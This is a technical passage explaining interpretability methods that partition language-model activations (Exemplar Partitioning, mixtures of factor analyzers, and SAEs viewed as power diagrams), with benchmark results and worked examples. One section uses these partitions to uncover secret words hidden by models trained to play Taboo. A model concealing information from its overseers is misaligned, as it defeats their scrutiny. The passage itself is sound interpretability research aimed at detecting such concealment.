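The five-point example had three regions in one order and two in another. To see how much the order matters in practice, Rumbelow partitioned layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five different orders. She then paired the regions from different runs one to one to maximize the total similarity between their means.

The results varied a lot between regions, and she found that a simple score partly predicts which ones will come back:

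$$D_i = \log_{10}\big(|C_i|\,c_i^2\big) .$$

A region with 100 members scores 1.9 if its coherence is 0.9 and 1.4 if its coherence is 0.5. A region with one member scores 0, although its coherence is perfect. The rank correlation between this score and the similarity of the paired means was about 0.68. The average cosine similarity was between 0.80 and 0.83 in the highest-scoring fifth of regions and between 0.59 and 0.62 in the lowest-scoring fifth.

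This lets a researcher set aside the doubtful regions after a single run. But a similarity of 0.8 still corresponds to an angle of about 37° between the two means, so even the most stable regions change between runs. The score also doesn't measure the boundaries, which depend on the exemplars, the activations that happened to arrive first. SAEs have a similar problem, since training one twice from different random starts gives different features.

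### Finding concepts in text

AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures how well a method can distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, a method uses 144 labelled texts, half of which contain the concept, and then scores 72 new ones. Rumbelow tested EP on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

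The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, with ties counting half. If two texts with the concept score 0.8 and 0.5, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

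EP sees no labels while it builds its regions, but it needs them afterwards to choose a region for each concept. It scores a text by the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region's representative, which may be the exemplar or the mean. It computes this score for every region, keeps the region with the best AUROC on the 144 labelled texts, and uses only that region on the new texts. The strongest SAE baseline, SAE-A, chooses its features in the same way. The results at $p = 1$, with 5,796 regions, were:

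| Method | Use of labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Supervised probe | fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| EP, region means | chooses a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | fits a classifier to word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE-A | chooses a feature | 0.911 |
| EP, exemplars | chooses a region | 0.832 |
| SAE with the feature listed for the concept | none when testing | 0.755 |

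In an earlier version of the paper, Rumbelow reported 0.881 at the same resolution, which put EP below SAE-A. Introductory material from that time still has the older figure.

EP's lead over SAE-A doesn't depend on picking the best resolution. With region means, four of the five resolutions she tried scored higher than SAE-A, and the fifth reached 0.889. EP also had fewer candidates to choose from than the SAE, which has about 16,000 features. EP needed 3.6 million tokens of text, while the SAE's training used 4 billion. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so if anything they should favor the SAE.

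Still, this is weaker evidence for regions than it looks. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, almost as much as EP, so many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. The scores in the two SAE rows also differ by 0.156, mainly because one of the methods is allowed to use labels to choose its feature. A researcher with no concept in mind would have to work out what each region means without labels.

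More importantly, the score never asks whether a token lies inside the region. It measures similarity to the representative, so the test treats each region mean as a direction. A mean can be an excellent detector even if the boundary around it cuts through the concept or takes in a lot of unrelated text. (Whether region membership alone keeps the information in an activation is a separate question, which Rumbelow tested with linear probes.)

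The exemplars' lower score, a drop of 0.105 at $p = 1$, supports the same conclusion. An exemplar comes from a single token in a single context and includes whatever was peculiar to that token, whereas averaging removes much of this. So the fixed exemplars that prevent runaway regions during construction are often poor summaries of the regions they define. Their scores didn't improve steadily at finer resolutions, perhaps because the choice of exemplars depends on which activations arrived first.

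### After instruction tuning

Since each exemplar comes with its text, we can compare the regions of two models even when their activation spaces have nothing in common. Rumbelow counts a region in model A and a region in model B as a match if each region's exemplar prompt, when run through the other model, produces an activation that falls in the other region.

She used EP to study how instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes a model's regions. She took one activation, at the final token, from each of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. She then measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions containing no harmless ones, a strict kind of purity.

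In Gemma-2-2B before tuning, this share was between 2% and 23%, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it reached 53% in the middle layers and fell to 18% in the last. After tuning, it was 99% for Gemma and 100% for Llama in the layers that separated the prompts best. Small regions can be pure by chance, so Rumbelow shuffled the labels without changing the regions, and the shares in the untuned models dropped to almost nothing. She also found that intervening on these regions affects whether the tuned models refuse harmful requests, which is some evidence that the regions matter to the models' behaviour.

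The tuned models' regions are thus nearly homogeneous for this one label. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they may also differ in style and subject, and a region's purity might partly reflect those differences.

An earlier version of the paper compared the regions for ordinary text from the Pile instead. At $p = 10$ in layer 12, Gemma had 203 regions before tuning and 145 after. When Rumbelow paired their exemplars, the median similarity was 0.24, and only 15 pairs exceeded 0.7. She concluded that tuning had reorganised most of the space, because regions from two runs on the same model were much more similar. But the comparison between runs used region means at finer resolutions, and single exemplars are noisier than means. Tuning could also have rotated the activations, which would lower the similarity of every pair without changing which texts belong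 together. Matching regions by their prompts would be a better test.

### Looking for a hidden word

In another experiment, Rumbelow used 21 models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without revealing it. She ran each model and the model it was made from on the same prompts, and recorded the activations just before the reply began. She looked for regions that only the Taboo model's activations fell in, and decoded these regions into tokens.

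For 19 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions was clearly related to the secret word. In 17 of them, the word itself was among the region's top four tokens. For the other two, "book" and "song", the decoded tokens were related words, such as "novels" and "singers". She found nothing useful for "rock" and "salt", even after trying six other layers.

The figure of 19 overstates how well the method would work for someone who didn't know the answer. Rumbelow listed the candidate regions without using the secret, but then searched the list for the region that best matched the secret. When she instead used a fixed rule and checked only the two regions where the Taboo model's activations were most over-represented, the secret was among the top four tokens for 13 models. For "chair", the highest-ranked region decoded to "Sure" and "OK". When she gave the decoded tokens to another model that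 had to guess the word, its guesses improved for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but got worse for "chair" and "flag".

The choice of layer also matters. In the model that hid "gold", the word was at or near the top of the decoded list in layers 28, 32 and 36, but more than 89,000 tokens down in layer 40. Changing the resolution from $p = 4$ to $p = 8$ did not change the secret's rank in the three models she tried.

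## Regions that have their own directions of variation

K-means and Exemplar Partitioning summarise a region by a single point, which loses whatever varies inside the region. In Llama-3.1-8B's "National" region, for example, the centroid shows that the token is "National", but not whether the sentence is about a hockey league or a congressional committee. Dividing the region until nothing important varies within any piece would take many pieces, and a list of them wouldn't show that they differ along only a few directions.

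Shafran and colleagues keep the region whole and also record where each activation lies within it. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996. Factor analysis explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. A single factor analyzer describes a flat surface, but a mixture of them can approximate a curved one piece by piece, as *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) points out.

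### The model

MFA treats each activation $x$ as the outcome of a random process. The process picks a region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, draws a short list $z$ of $q$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, and computes

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre. The matrix $W_k$ has $q$ columns, called loadings, and each loading is a direction in which the region's members vary. Together the loadings span the region's local subspace. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across the layer's units, and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds its variances.

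The members of a region then form a Gaussian cloud, stretched along the loadings, with covariance

$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi .$$

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 units, so a full covariance matrix would need over 8 million numbers per region, whereas ten directions of variation, called loadings, need about 41,000 numbers per region.

The probability that $x$ came from region $k$, called the region's responsibility for $x$, follows from Bayes' theorem:

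$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)} ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, C)$ is the density at $x$ of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. The best estimate of the activation's local coordinates in that region is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k) ,$$

and the region's reconstruction of the activation is $\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$. If several regions share responsibility, MFA averages their reconstructions, weighted by $r_k$.

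### One region in numbers

For example, a layer might have two units and a region A with centre (10,0), one loading (0,2) and noise of variance 1 in both units. The activations in A then have variance 1 along the first axis and $2^2 + 1 = 5$ along the second.

The activation (11,5) differs from the centroid (10,0) by (1,5). Since $W^\top \Psi^{-1} W = 4$ and $W^\top \Psi^{-1}(x-\mu) = 2 \times 5 = 10$, the local coordinate is $10/(1+4) = 2$. The reconstruction is $(10,0) + 2 \times (0,2) = (10,4)$, which leaves a remainder of (1,1). The squared error is therefore 2, compared with 26 when the centroid alone is used as the reconstruction.

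The first entry of the remainder stays at 1 because region A has no loading in that direction. The second is 1 rather than 0 because the model treats a fifth of the variance along that axis as noise and shrinks the coordinate accordingly. Projecting onto the loading without this shrinkage would give a coordinate of 2.5.

Suppose there is also a region B with centre (14,5) and the same loading, noise and probability $\pi$ as A. The activation is 3 from B's centre and 5.1 from A's, so k-means would assign it to B. MFA divides each squared displacement by the variance along that axis, which gives $1/1 + 25/5 = 6$ for A and $9/1 + 0/5 = 9$ for B. The activation's density under A is therefore $e^{(9-6)/2} \approx 4.5$ times its density under B, so A has 82% of the responsibility. The activation is far from A's centre, but in a direction in which members of A usually vary.

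MFA gives each region its own measure of distance, whereas k-means uses the same one for every region. MFA's regions overlap, so a researcher who wants a partition has to assign each activation to the region with the highest responsibility for it. The resulting boundaries are curved if the clouds have different shapes.

### Training and reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each region ten loadings and trained each MFA on 100 million activations from the Pile. They chose the initial centres by running k-means on a sample of 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters together to make the training activations as probable as possible. Completely random starting centres often led to poor solutions, so the method still depends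 on k-means to some extent.

The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The scale of the activations differs between layers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and layer | k-means, 1,000 | k-means, 32,000 | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
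| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

In every row, an MFA with 1,000 regions does at least as well as k-means with 32,000. It stores about a third as many vectors (a centre and ten loadings per region), but uses ten extra numbers to describe each activation. Activations in the same region therefore differ a good deal, and a sizeable part of the difference lies in a few directions.

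Shafran and colleagues state that SAEs reconstruct better in all settings, but their figures include two exceptions. The largest MFA is slightly ahead at layer 18 of Gemma. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centroids has less than a third of the SAE's error, which suggests that this SAE fit the activations poorly, so that result can't count as a success for MFA in particular.

### Broad and narrow regions

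To find out what the regions contain, Shafran and colleagues sampled some of them and gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, 25 typical contexts from each. A region counted as narrow if its contexts shared one token or a fixed phrase, and as broad if they covered a range of things within a theme.

One broad region in Llama covers genres of film and television. Moving an activation towards its centroid makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Adding one of its loadings makes "fantasy" and "realms" more likely, and adding another does the same for "detective" and "espionage". A narrow region in Gemma contains uses of the word "developing", and its loadings separate developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development.

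Larger MFAs had a higher share of narrow regions. In Gemma the regions became mostly narrow, while in Llama most stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The same number of regions can therefore give groups of tokens in one model and groups of topics in another. The broad and narrow labels are reliable, since three people and GPT-5-mini gave the same label to each of the 29 regions that all of them labelled.

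The researchers also labelled each loading as semantic, if it separated contexts by meaning, or syntactic, if it separated them by form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Broad regions had more semantic loadings and narrow regions had more syntactic ones. This result is weaker because agreement between people on 58 loadings was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

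There is also a mathematical problem with interpreting single loadings. If $Q$ is any rotation of the $q$ local coordinates, then

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top = W_k W_k^\top ,$$

so the rotated loadings fit the data exactly as well. The data determine the local subspace but not the directions within it that the loadings happen to follow. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and present their examples of single loadings as qualitative evidence.

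### Concepts spread over neighbouring regions

Several nearby regions often share a theme. For example, regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions lie close together in activation space. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, found the three nearest centroids to each, and asked GPT-5-mini how many of these neighbours shared the region's main theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

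On average, 39% of the neighbours shared the theme. Randomly chosen regions would probably share it far less often, though the researchers give no such baseline. Most neighbours were still about something else, so distance between centroids is only a rough guide to which regions belong together.

MFA has a milder version of the scattering that Shafran and colleagues object to in SAEs. It keeps each region's directions of variation together, but it does not connect the region for happiness to the one for surprise.

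### Finding where a fact is stored

Localization tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One is RAVEL, which contains the geography questions from the opening section, and the other is the multiple-choice task.

For each task, an algorithm learns a mask that selects some of a method's parts. The test then replaces the selected parts with those from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. PCA, SAEs and MFA each supply different parts to choose from. Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), used alone, chooses among the activation's own coordinates, while Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses labels to fit new directions for the task. The table shows accuracy in percent:

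| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
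| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats SAEs on all eight tasks and is close to DAS on most of RAVEL. It does worse on multiple choice, where DAS leads it by 12 and 21 points and even PCA beats it in Llama.

The comparison with SAEs is not quite fair, though. Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs for this test, with 25 to 250 regions, rather than using the large ones described above. They trained them on the benchmark's own training data and reported the best combination of settings, whereas the SAEs had learned from general text. MFA's lead also depends on the layer. For the country task in Gemma, the SAEs were ahead at every layer from 6 to 12.

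Two further experiments help to show which parts of the model matter. One let the mask choose only centroids, the ablation in Gemma that the opening section described. The other replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has the same number of loadings as one region but no division into regions:

| Parts available in Gemma-2-2B | RAVEL (continent, language, country) | Multiple choice |
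|---|---|---|
| Centroids and local offsets | 86, 64, 60 | 80 |
| Centroids only | 86, 64, 59 | 39 |
| A single factor analyzer | same as the full MFA | 35 |

On RAVEL, the centroids alone are sufficient, but so is a single factor analyzer without regions. Information about geography is apparently available both from the region an activation belongs to and from its position along a few directions shared by all activations. RAVEL therefore can't show that regions are the better description.

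On multiple choice, neither half of the model is enough on its own. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local directions in complex settings. However, PCA scored 78% in Gemma and 74% in Llama without any regions. The single factor analyzer had at most 50 loadings, so it may have failed because it had too few directions, not because they were global. A fairer test would give it as many loadings as all the regions combined, as far as the layer's size allows.

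### Steering towards a centroid

To steer with MFA, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to a centroid:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the activation (11, 5) moves halfway to A's centre, to (10.5, 2.5). Adding a multiple of the centroid instead, as one would with an SAE direction, worked much worse. In a trial at layer 18 of Gemma, the mean score fell from 0.24 to 0.12. This makes sense if a centroid represents a point in activation space rather than a direction.

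In the main experiment, the researchers had the models continue the words "I think that" while steering them towards one of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features per layer. Following AxBench, GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The final score combines the two ratings and has a maximum of 2. It is reported at the best steering strength for each concept.

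MFA's median score was roughly double that of SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though MFA did not improve on SAEs at Llama's layer 8. MFA also beat difference-in-means in most settings. That method computes a direction from labelled texts by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. But the supervised method ReFT-r1 and ordinary prompting both did better than MFA. Larger MFAs did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

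In the trial at layer 18, on 100 centroids and 100 features, the mean scores were 0.24 for MFA and 0.195 for SAEs, a much smaller gap than the doubled median suggests. MFA's continuations were also somewhat less fluent, scoring about 0.85 to 0.90 in Gemma compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs. Each method had to express its own concepts, and a broad theme like films may be easier to express than the specific description of an SAE feature, so part of MFA's advantage may come from easier targets.

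*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) avoided this last problem by giving every method the same six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. It drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, steered the model towards them, and scored the outputs for relevance, fluency, instruction-following and variety. A representation of animals that produced only dogs would score lower on variety.

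Averaged over the six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, MFA scored 1.40 out of 2 and SAEs scored 0.99. But random points scattered evenly around the mean of the concept's activations scored 1.39 without any learned directions. The centre therefore accounted for most of MFA's success in this model, although the same baseline scored much lower in the other three models. A plain factor analyzer scored 1.58, but it had the advantage of being trained on the concept's activations, whereas MFA and SAEs learned from general text and used labelled examples only to select a region or features.

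Results for days of the week varied a lot between models:

| Model | MFA | SAE | Factor analyzer for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.34 | 0.61 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.55 | 0.54 | 1.72 |

MFA beat SAEs in three models but nearly failed in Llama. It may have done poorly because the test uses a single region per concept, while days of the week may cover several regions in Llama or share one with other words. The test also steers with every method by moving activations towards a point, which suits centroids better than SAE directions.

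### Testing the interpretability score

Shafran and colleagues report that people can interpret 96% of MFA's description of an activation but only 29% of an SAE's. The score is the combined length of the interpretable parts divided by the combined length of all the parts:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ interpretable}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

MFA describes an activation with two parts, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the offset $W_k\hat z_k$, whereas an SAE uses one part for each active feature, and there may be dozens.

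The tests for interpretability also differed. For the offset, graduate students checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the farthest members lacked. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each feature's existing description was relevant to the context. An offset can therefore pass without a description of what the subspace represents, as long as ten neighbours have something in common, whereas a meaningful SAE feature fails if its description is vague or mistaken.

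The formula also favours methods with a few large parts. In the worked example, the parts are (10,0) and (0,4), with lengths 10 and 4. If people could interpret only the centroid, the score would still be 10/14, or 71%. The formula ignores the remainder (1,1), so it doesn't penalise poor reconstruction. K-means, which has a single part, would score 100% whenever its centroid had a sensible theme.

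An MFA centroid also includes the large offset that all activations in a layer share. SAEs usually store this offset in a separate term, which the formula omits. The gap between 96% and 29% therefore doesn't measure how much more people understand with MFA. In a better comparison, people would use each description to predict something about new inputs, and both methods would have the same reconstruction error.

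### Assumptions that may fail

MFA models each region as a Gaussian, which is densest at its centre. If the activations in a region form a ring, as they may for some concepts with a curved shape, the centre is empty. The loadings can span the ring's plane, but the Gaussian still places most of its probability inside the ring. Steering towards the centroid then moves the activation to a place the network may never use.

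Every region also has the same number of loadings, ten. A region that varies in twenty ways has to treat about half of them as noise, while one that varies in two has eight more loadings than it needs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Structuring Sparsity* that concepts in the image model DINOv3 used about three dimensions on average, even when their method allowed 16. Ten loadings may be plenty for one concept, but a region that contains a whole topic can vary in many unrelated ways.

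The noise $\Psi$ is also the same for every region. If members of region A actually differed by only about 0.1 along the first axis, the activation (11,5) would be ten times as far from the centre as usual in that direction. But with a noise variance of 1, that distance would be typical under the model. The model can therefore assign activations to a narrow region of nearly identical tokens even when they don't belong there.

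As in Exemplar Partitioning, even an unfamiliar activation gets a region, because responsibilities always add up to 1. With regions A and B above, B gets almost all the responsibility for an activation at (100,0), even though the activation is far from both. A researcher has to check the density or the reconstruction error to notice this. Shafran and colleagues list poor reconstruction of rare or new activations as a key limitation, and adding regions doesn't help with kinds of activation that never occurred in training.

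The most important assumption is that each activation comes from one region. If one concept contributes (10,0) and another contributes (0,10), an activation with both is their sum, (10,10). A mixture of regions centred on the two contributions can split responsibility for the activation between them, but an equal split gives the average of the two centres, (5,5).

Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They placed 128 simple shapes, such as line segments, circles and spheres, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point the sum of points from four of them. They measured how much of the variance in each shape's contribution each method recovered. MFA recovered 38% and an SAE 53%, while methods that add up a few small subspaces recovered 93–97%. Keeping MFA's learned subspaces but adding their contributions together raised recovery to 88%, so the subspaces were mostly right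 and most of the failure came from assigning each activation to only one region.

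## Activations that carry several concepts at once

A partition assigns each activation to one region, even if the activation carries several concepts. A region for happy sentences about food therefore represents both happiness and food, and happy sentences about the weather need a different region. The main objection to describing a network's representations by partitions is the number of regions this requires, since each combination of concepts needs its own.

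### Counting the combinations

Suppose a layer represents 20 concepts, each either present or absent, and each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Then 20 directions are enough to describe every activation. A partition whose regions are pure for all 20 concepts needs a region for every combination, which makes $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. If there are 1,000 concepts and exactly three are present at a time, the number of combinations is

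$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000 .$$

Any one concept is present in 498,501 of these regions, and nothing in the partition records that they have it in common.

*Representation Learning* (2012) gives a general version of this argument. Clustering needs parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions it distinguishes, because each region has its own parameters. When features can be active together, the same features can be reused in exponentially many combinations. Olah (2023) likewise writes in *Distributed Representations* that representations must be split into independent components to escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of regions as dimensions are added.

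The need for examples is a serious problem in practice. Rumbelow used 15 million tokens for her finest partition of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Even if every token had contained a different set of three concepts, they would have covered less than a tenth of the 166 million combinations.

However, the count assumes that every combination of concepts occurs. Twenty mutually exclusive concepts, such as 20 different words that a token might be, need only 20 regions. Twenty nested concepts, each implying the next as "dog" implies "mammal" and "mammal" implies "animal", need 21. Suppose the 1,000 concepts consist of 900 words, 90 topics and 10 grammatical roles, and each activation has one of each. That leaves 810,000 combinations, or 9,000 if each word occurs with only five of the topics and two of the roles.

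A few regions can also cover most activations when concepts are rare, even if the concepts are independent. If each of 20 independent concepts is present in 1% of activations, then 98.3% of activations contain one concept or none, and 21 regions are enough to cover these. The other 1.7% contain several concepts, and may be the ones a researcher most wants to understand.

The count also depends on requiring the regions to be pure for every concept. A researcher who only wants to know whether a sentence is happy needs only two regions. But a clustering algorithm without labels has no information about which concept matters.

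Twenty directions are enough because the model represents a combination of concepts as the sum of their directions. If it represented happiness about food and happiness about the weather by unrelated vectors, a list of directions would also need an entry for each, and directions would lose much of their advantage.

### One concept in many regions

Rumbelow describes how her method, Exemplar Partitioning, runs into this problem. Suppose the activation at a colour word depends strongly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and still less on the word's grammatical role. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, a coarse partition may have 10 regions, one per colour. A finer one splits each colour by language, giving 20 regions, and a still finer one splits each of those by grammatical role, giving 60. None of these partitions has a single region for French across all colours.

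In an online discussion of the method, one reader gave the example of happiness. One region might contain activations about happiness, yellow and sunshine, and another those about happiness and delicious food. Both regions exclude sadness, but neither contains all the happy activations or is about happiness alone. The reader thought that finding complete regions was the main reason to work without labels, since labelled examples already make it easy to find a direction for a known concept.

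A model may have learned two representations of happiness. Forcing them into one would then give a feature that looks better to people but describes the model less accurately. Labelled examples may also cover only what researchers think of. A dataset of harmful requests, for instance, may leave out kinds of harm that the model represents differently. Sparsity doesn't require features that people can name, only that each input activates few of them.

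These positions predict different results. A researcher could take the vector that separates happy from unhappy sentences about food and add it to activations from unhappy sentences about the weather. If the model then writes cheerfully about the weather, the partition has split a single representation of happiness. If the vector works only for food, the model probably represents happiness separately for the two topics. In the same discussion, she said that good tests are typically causal and that her own small experiments of this sort were not yet conclusive.

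Her experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red" shows the splitting on a small scale. In one version, the final colour was always red or blue, so yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse partition had two regions, one for each final colour. The finer partition split each of these by the bracketed colour, giving four regions. Prompts containing yellow were therefore divided between two regions, and no single region corresponded to yellow.

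The distances to the exemplars preserve some of the information lost by assigning an activation to one region. When all three colours could come last and the partition had one region for each, the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. A researcher could therefore identify both colours by ranking the distances. But an activation near two exemplars isn't necessarily their sum, so the ranking doesn't break the activation down into contributions.

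### What region membership preserves

To measure how much information the regions lose, Rumbelow used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict labels such as a text's topic, its sentiment or its programming language. One probe received the fraction of a text's tokens in each region. Another received the average of the text's activations. The table compares their accuracy in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

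| Number of regions | Accuracy as a share of the full-activation probe's |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These ratios understate the loss. With 203 regions, the probe's accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 95.9% for the full activations. If texts with and without a label are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the 203 regions kept only 62% of the improvement over guessing, and the finest partition kept about 80%. The finest partition also gave its probe 20,295 numbers per text, while the average activation has 2,304.

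The test provides little evidence about the counting argument, because each probe uses a whole text. A text of 100 tokens may fall in dozens of regions, some indicating its topic and others its sentiment. The probe can then predict both labels even if no single region is pure for both. For a single token, knowing which of 203 regions it falls in gives at most 7.7 bits, which is not enough to record eight independent concepts that are each present half the time. Even 20,295 regions can record only 14 such concepts.

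Other measurements in the same paper show larger losses. When Rumbelow rebuilt each activation from its region's mean direction and the distance along that direction, the 203 regions explained 53% of the variance. On a version of RAVEL, the benchmark of geography questions, editing activations through the regions scored only 0.06 for changing the intended attribute. She warns that the probe results do not imply that the regions preserve the same share of an activation's information.

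She also compared the regions with the features of an SAE trained on the same layer. For each region mean and each SAE feature, she collected the highest-scoring tokens, up to 100. She measured overlap with F1, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined size of the two sets, so two sets of 100 that share 50 tokens have an F1 of 0.5. About one in five of the 203 regions had an SAE feature with an F1 above 0.5. With 20,295 regions, the share fell to 11%, and 6.7% of the SAE's features had a matching region. This test again treats the region means as directions, so it doesn't compare the regions themselves with the sets of tokens that activate each feature. A low overlap also doesn't show which method missed something.

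### An SAE also divides the space

An SAE has regions of its own, although researchers usually describe it as a list of directions. Its encoder computes a score $w_i\cdot x + b_i$ for each feature $i$ and sets some of the scores to zero. A ReLU SAE keeps the positive scores, a JumpReLU SAE keeps the scores above a threshold, and a TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's decoder vector $d_i$ and adds the results to a constant $c$. If $S$ is the set of active features, the reconstruction is

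$$\hat x = c + \sum_{i\in S} (w_i\cdot x + b_i)\, d_i .$$

As long as the set $S$ of active features stays the same, the SAE's output is a single affine function of $x$. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) uses this to describe SAEs as partitions. Each set of active features corresponds to a convex, flat-sided region, and the SAE applies a different affine map in each region. With $d$ features, there are $2^d$ possible sets for a ReLU SAE and $\binom{d}{K}$ for a TopK SAE.

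A TopK SAE with 1,000 features and $K = 3$ can therefore have up to 166,167,000 regions, the same number as in the objection to clustering. K-means would store a separate centroid for each region, but the SAE stores only 1,000 encoder vectors, 1,000 decoder vectors and their constants, because its regions share features.

### A power diagram with three features

K-means regions form a Voronoi partition. Budd and colleagues show that the regions of a TopK SAE form a power diagram, a generalisation in which each centroid $\mu_i$ also has a weight $\alpha_i$. A point $x$ belongs to the region with the smallest value of

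$$\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2 - \alpha_i .$$

If all the weights are equal, this is an ordinary Voronoi partition. A larger weight moves a region's boundaries outwards, but they stay flat because the $\lVert x\rVert^2$ term cancels when we compare two regions.

For example, a layer might have two units and an SAE with three features. If the encoder vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the constants $b_i$ are 0, 0 and −2, the features' scores are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 2$. With $K = 2$, the SAE keeps the two highest scores, so there are three possible pairs of active features.

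The centroid of a pair's region is the average of its encoder vectors, and the weight is

$$\beta_S = \lVert \nu_S\rVert^2 + \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i\in S} b_i ,$$

where $\nu_S$ is the centroid. With this weight, the quantity to minimise becomes $\lVert x\rVert^2$ minus twice the average score of the features in $S$. The smallest value therefore belongs to the pair with the highest scores, which is the pair that TopK selects. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the activation (1.5, 1):

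| Active pair | Where it is active | Centroid | Weight | Squared distance to centroid | Distance minus weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | both coordinates below 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | $x_1$ above 2 and above $x_2$ | (1, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 3 | $x_2$ above 2 and above $x_1$ | (0.5, 1) | −0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The nearest centroid belongs to features 1 and 3, but subtracting the weights puts the activation in the region of features 1 and 2. This agrees with the scores, which are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

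The centroids (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) lie outside their own regions because neither has a coordinate above 2. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) notes that this is likely in power diagrams. Unlike k-means centroids, these centroids are not averages of the activations in their regions, so a researcher can't use them as typical examples.

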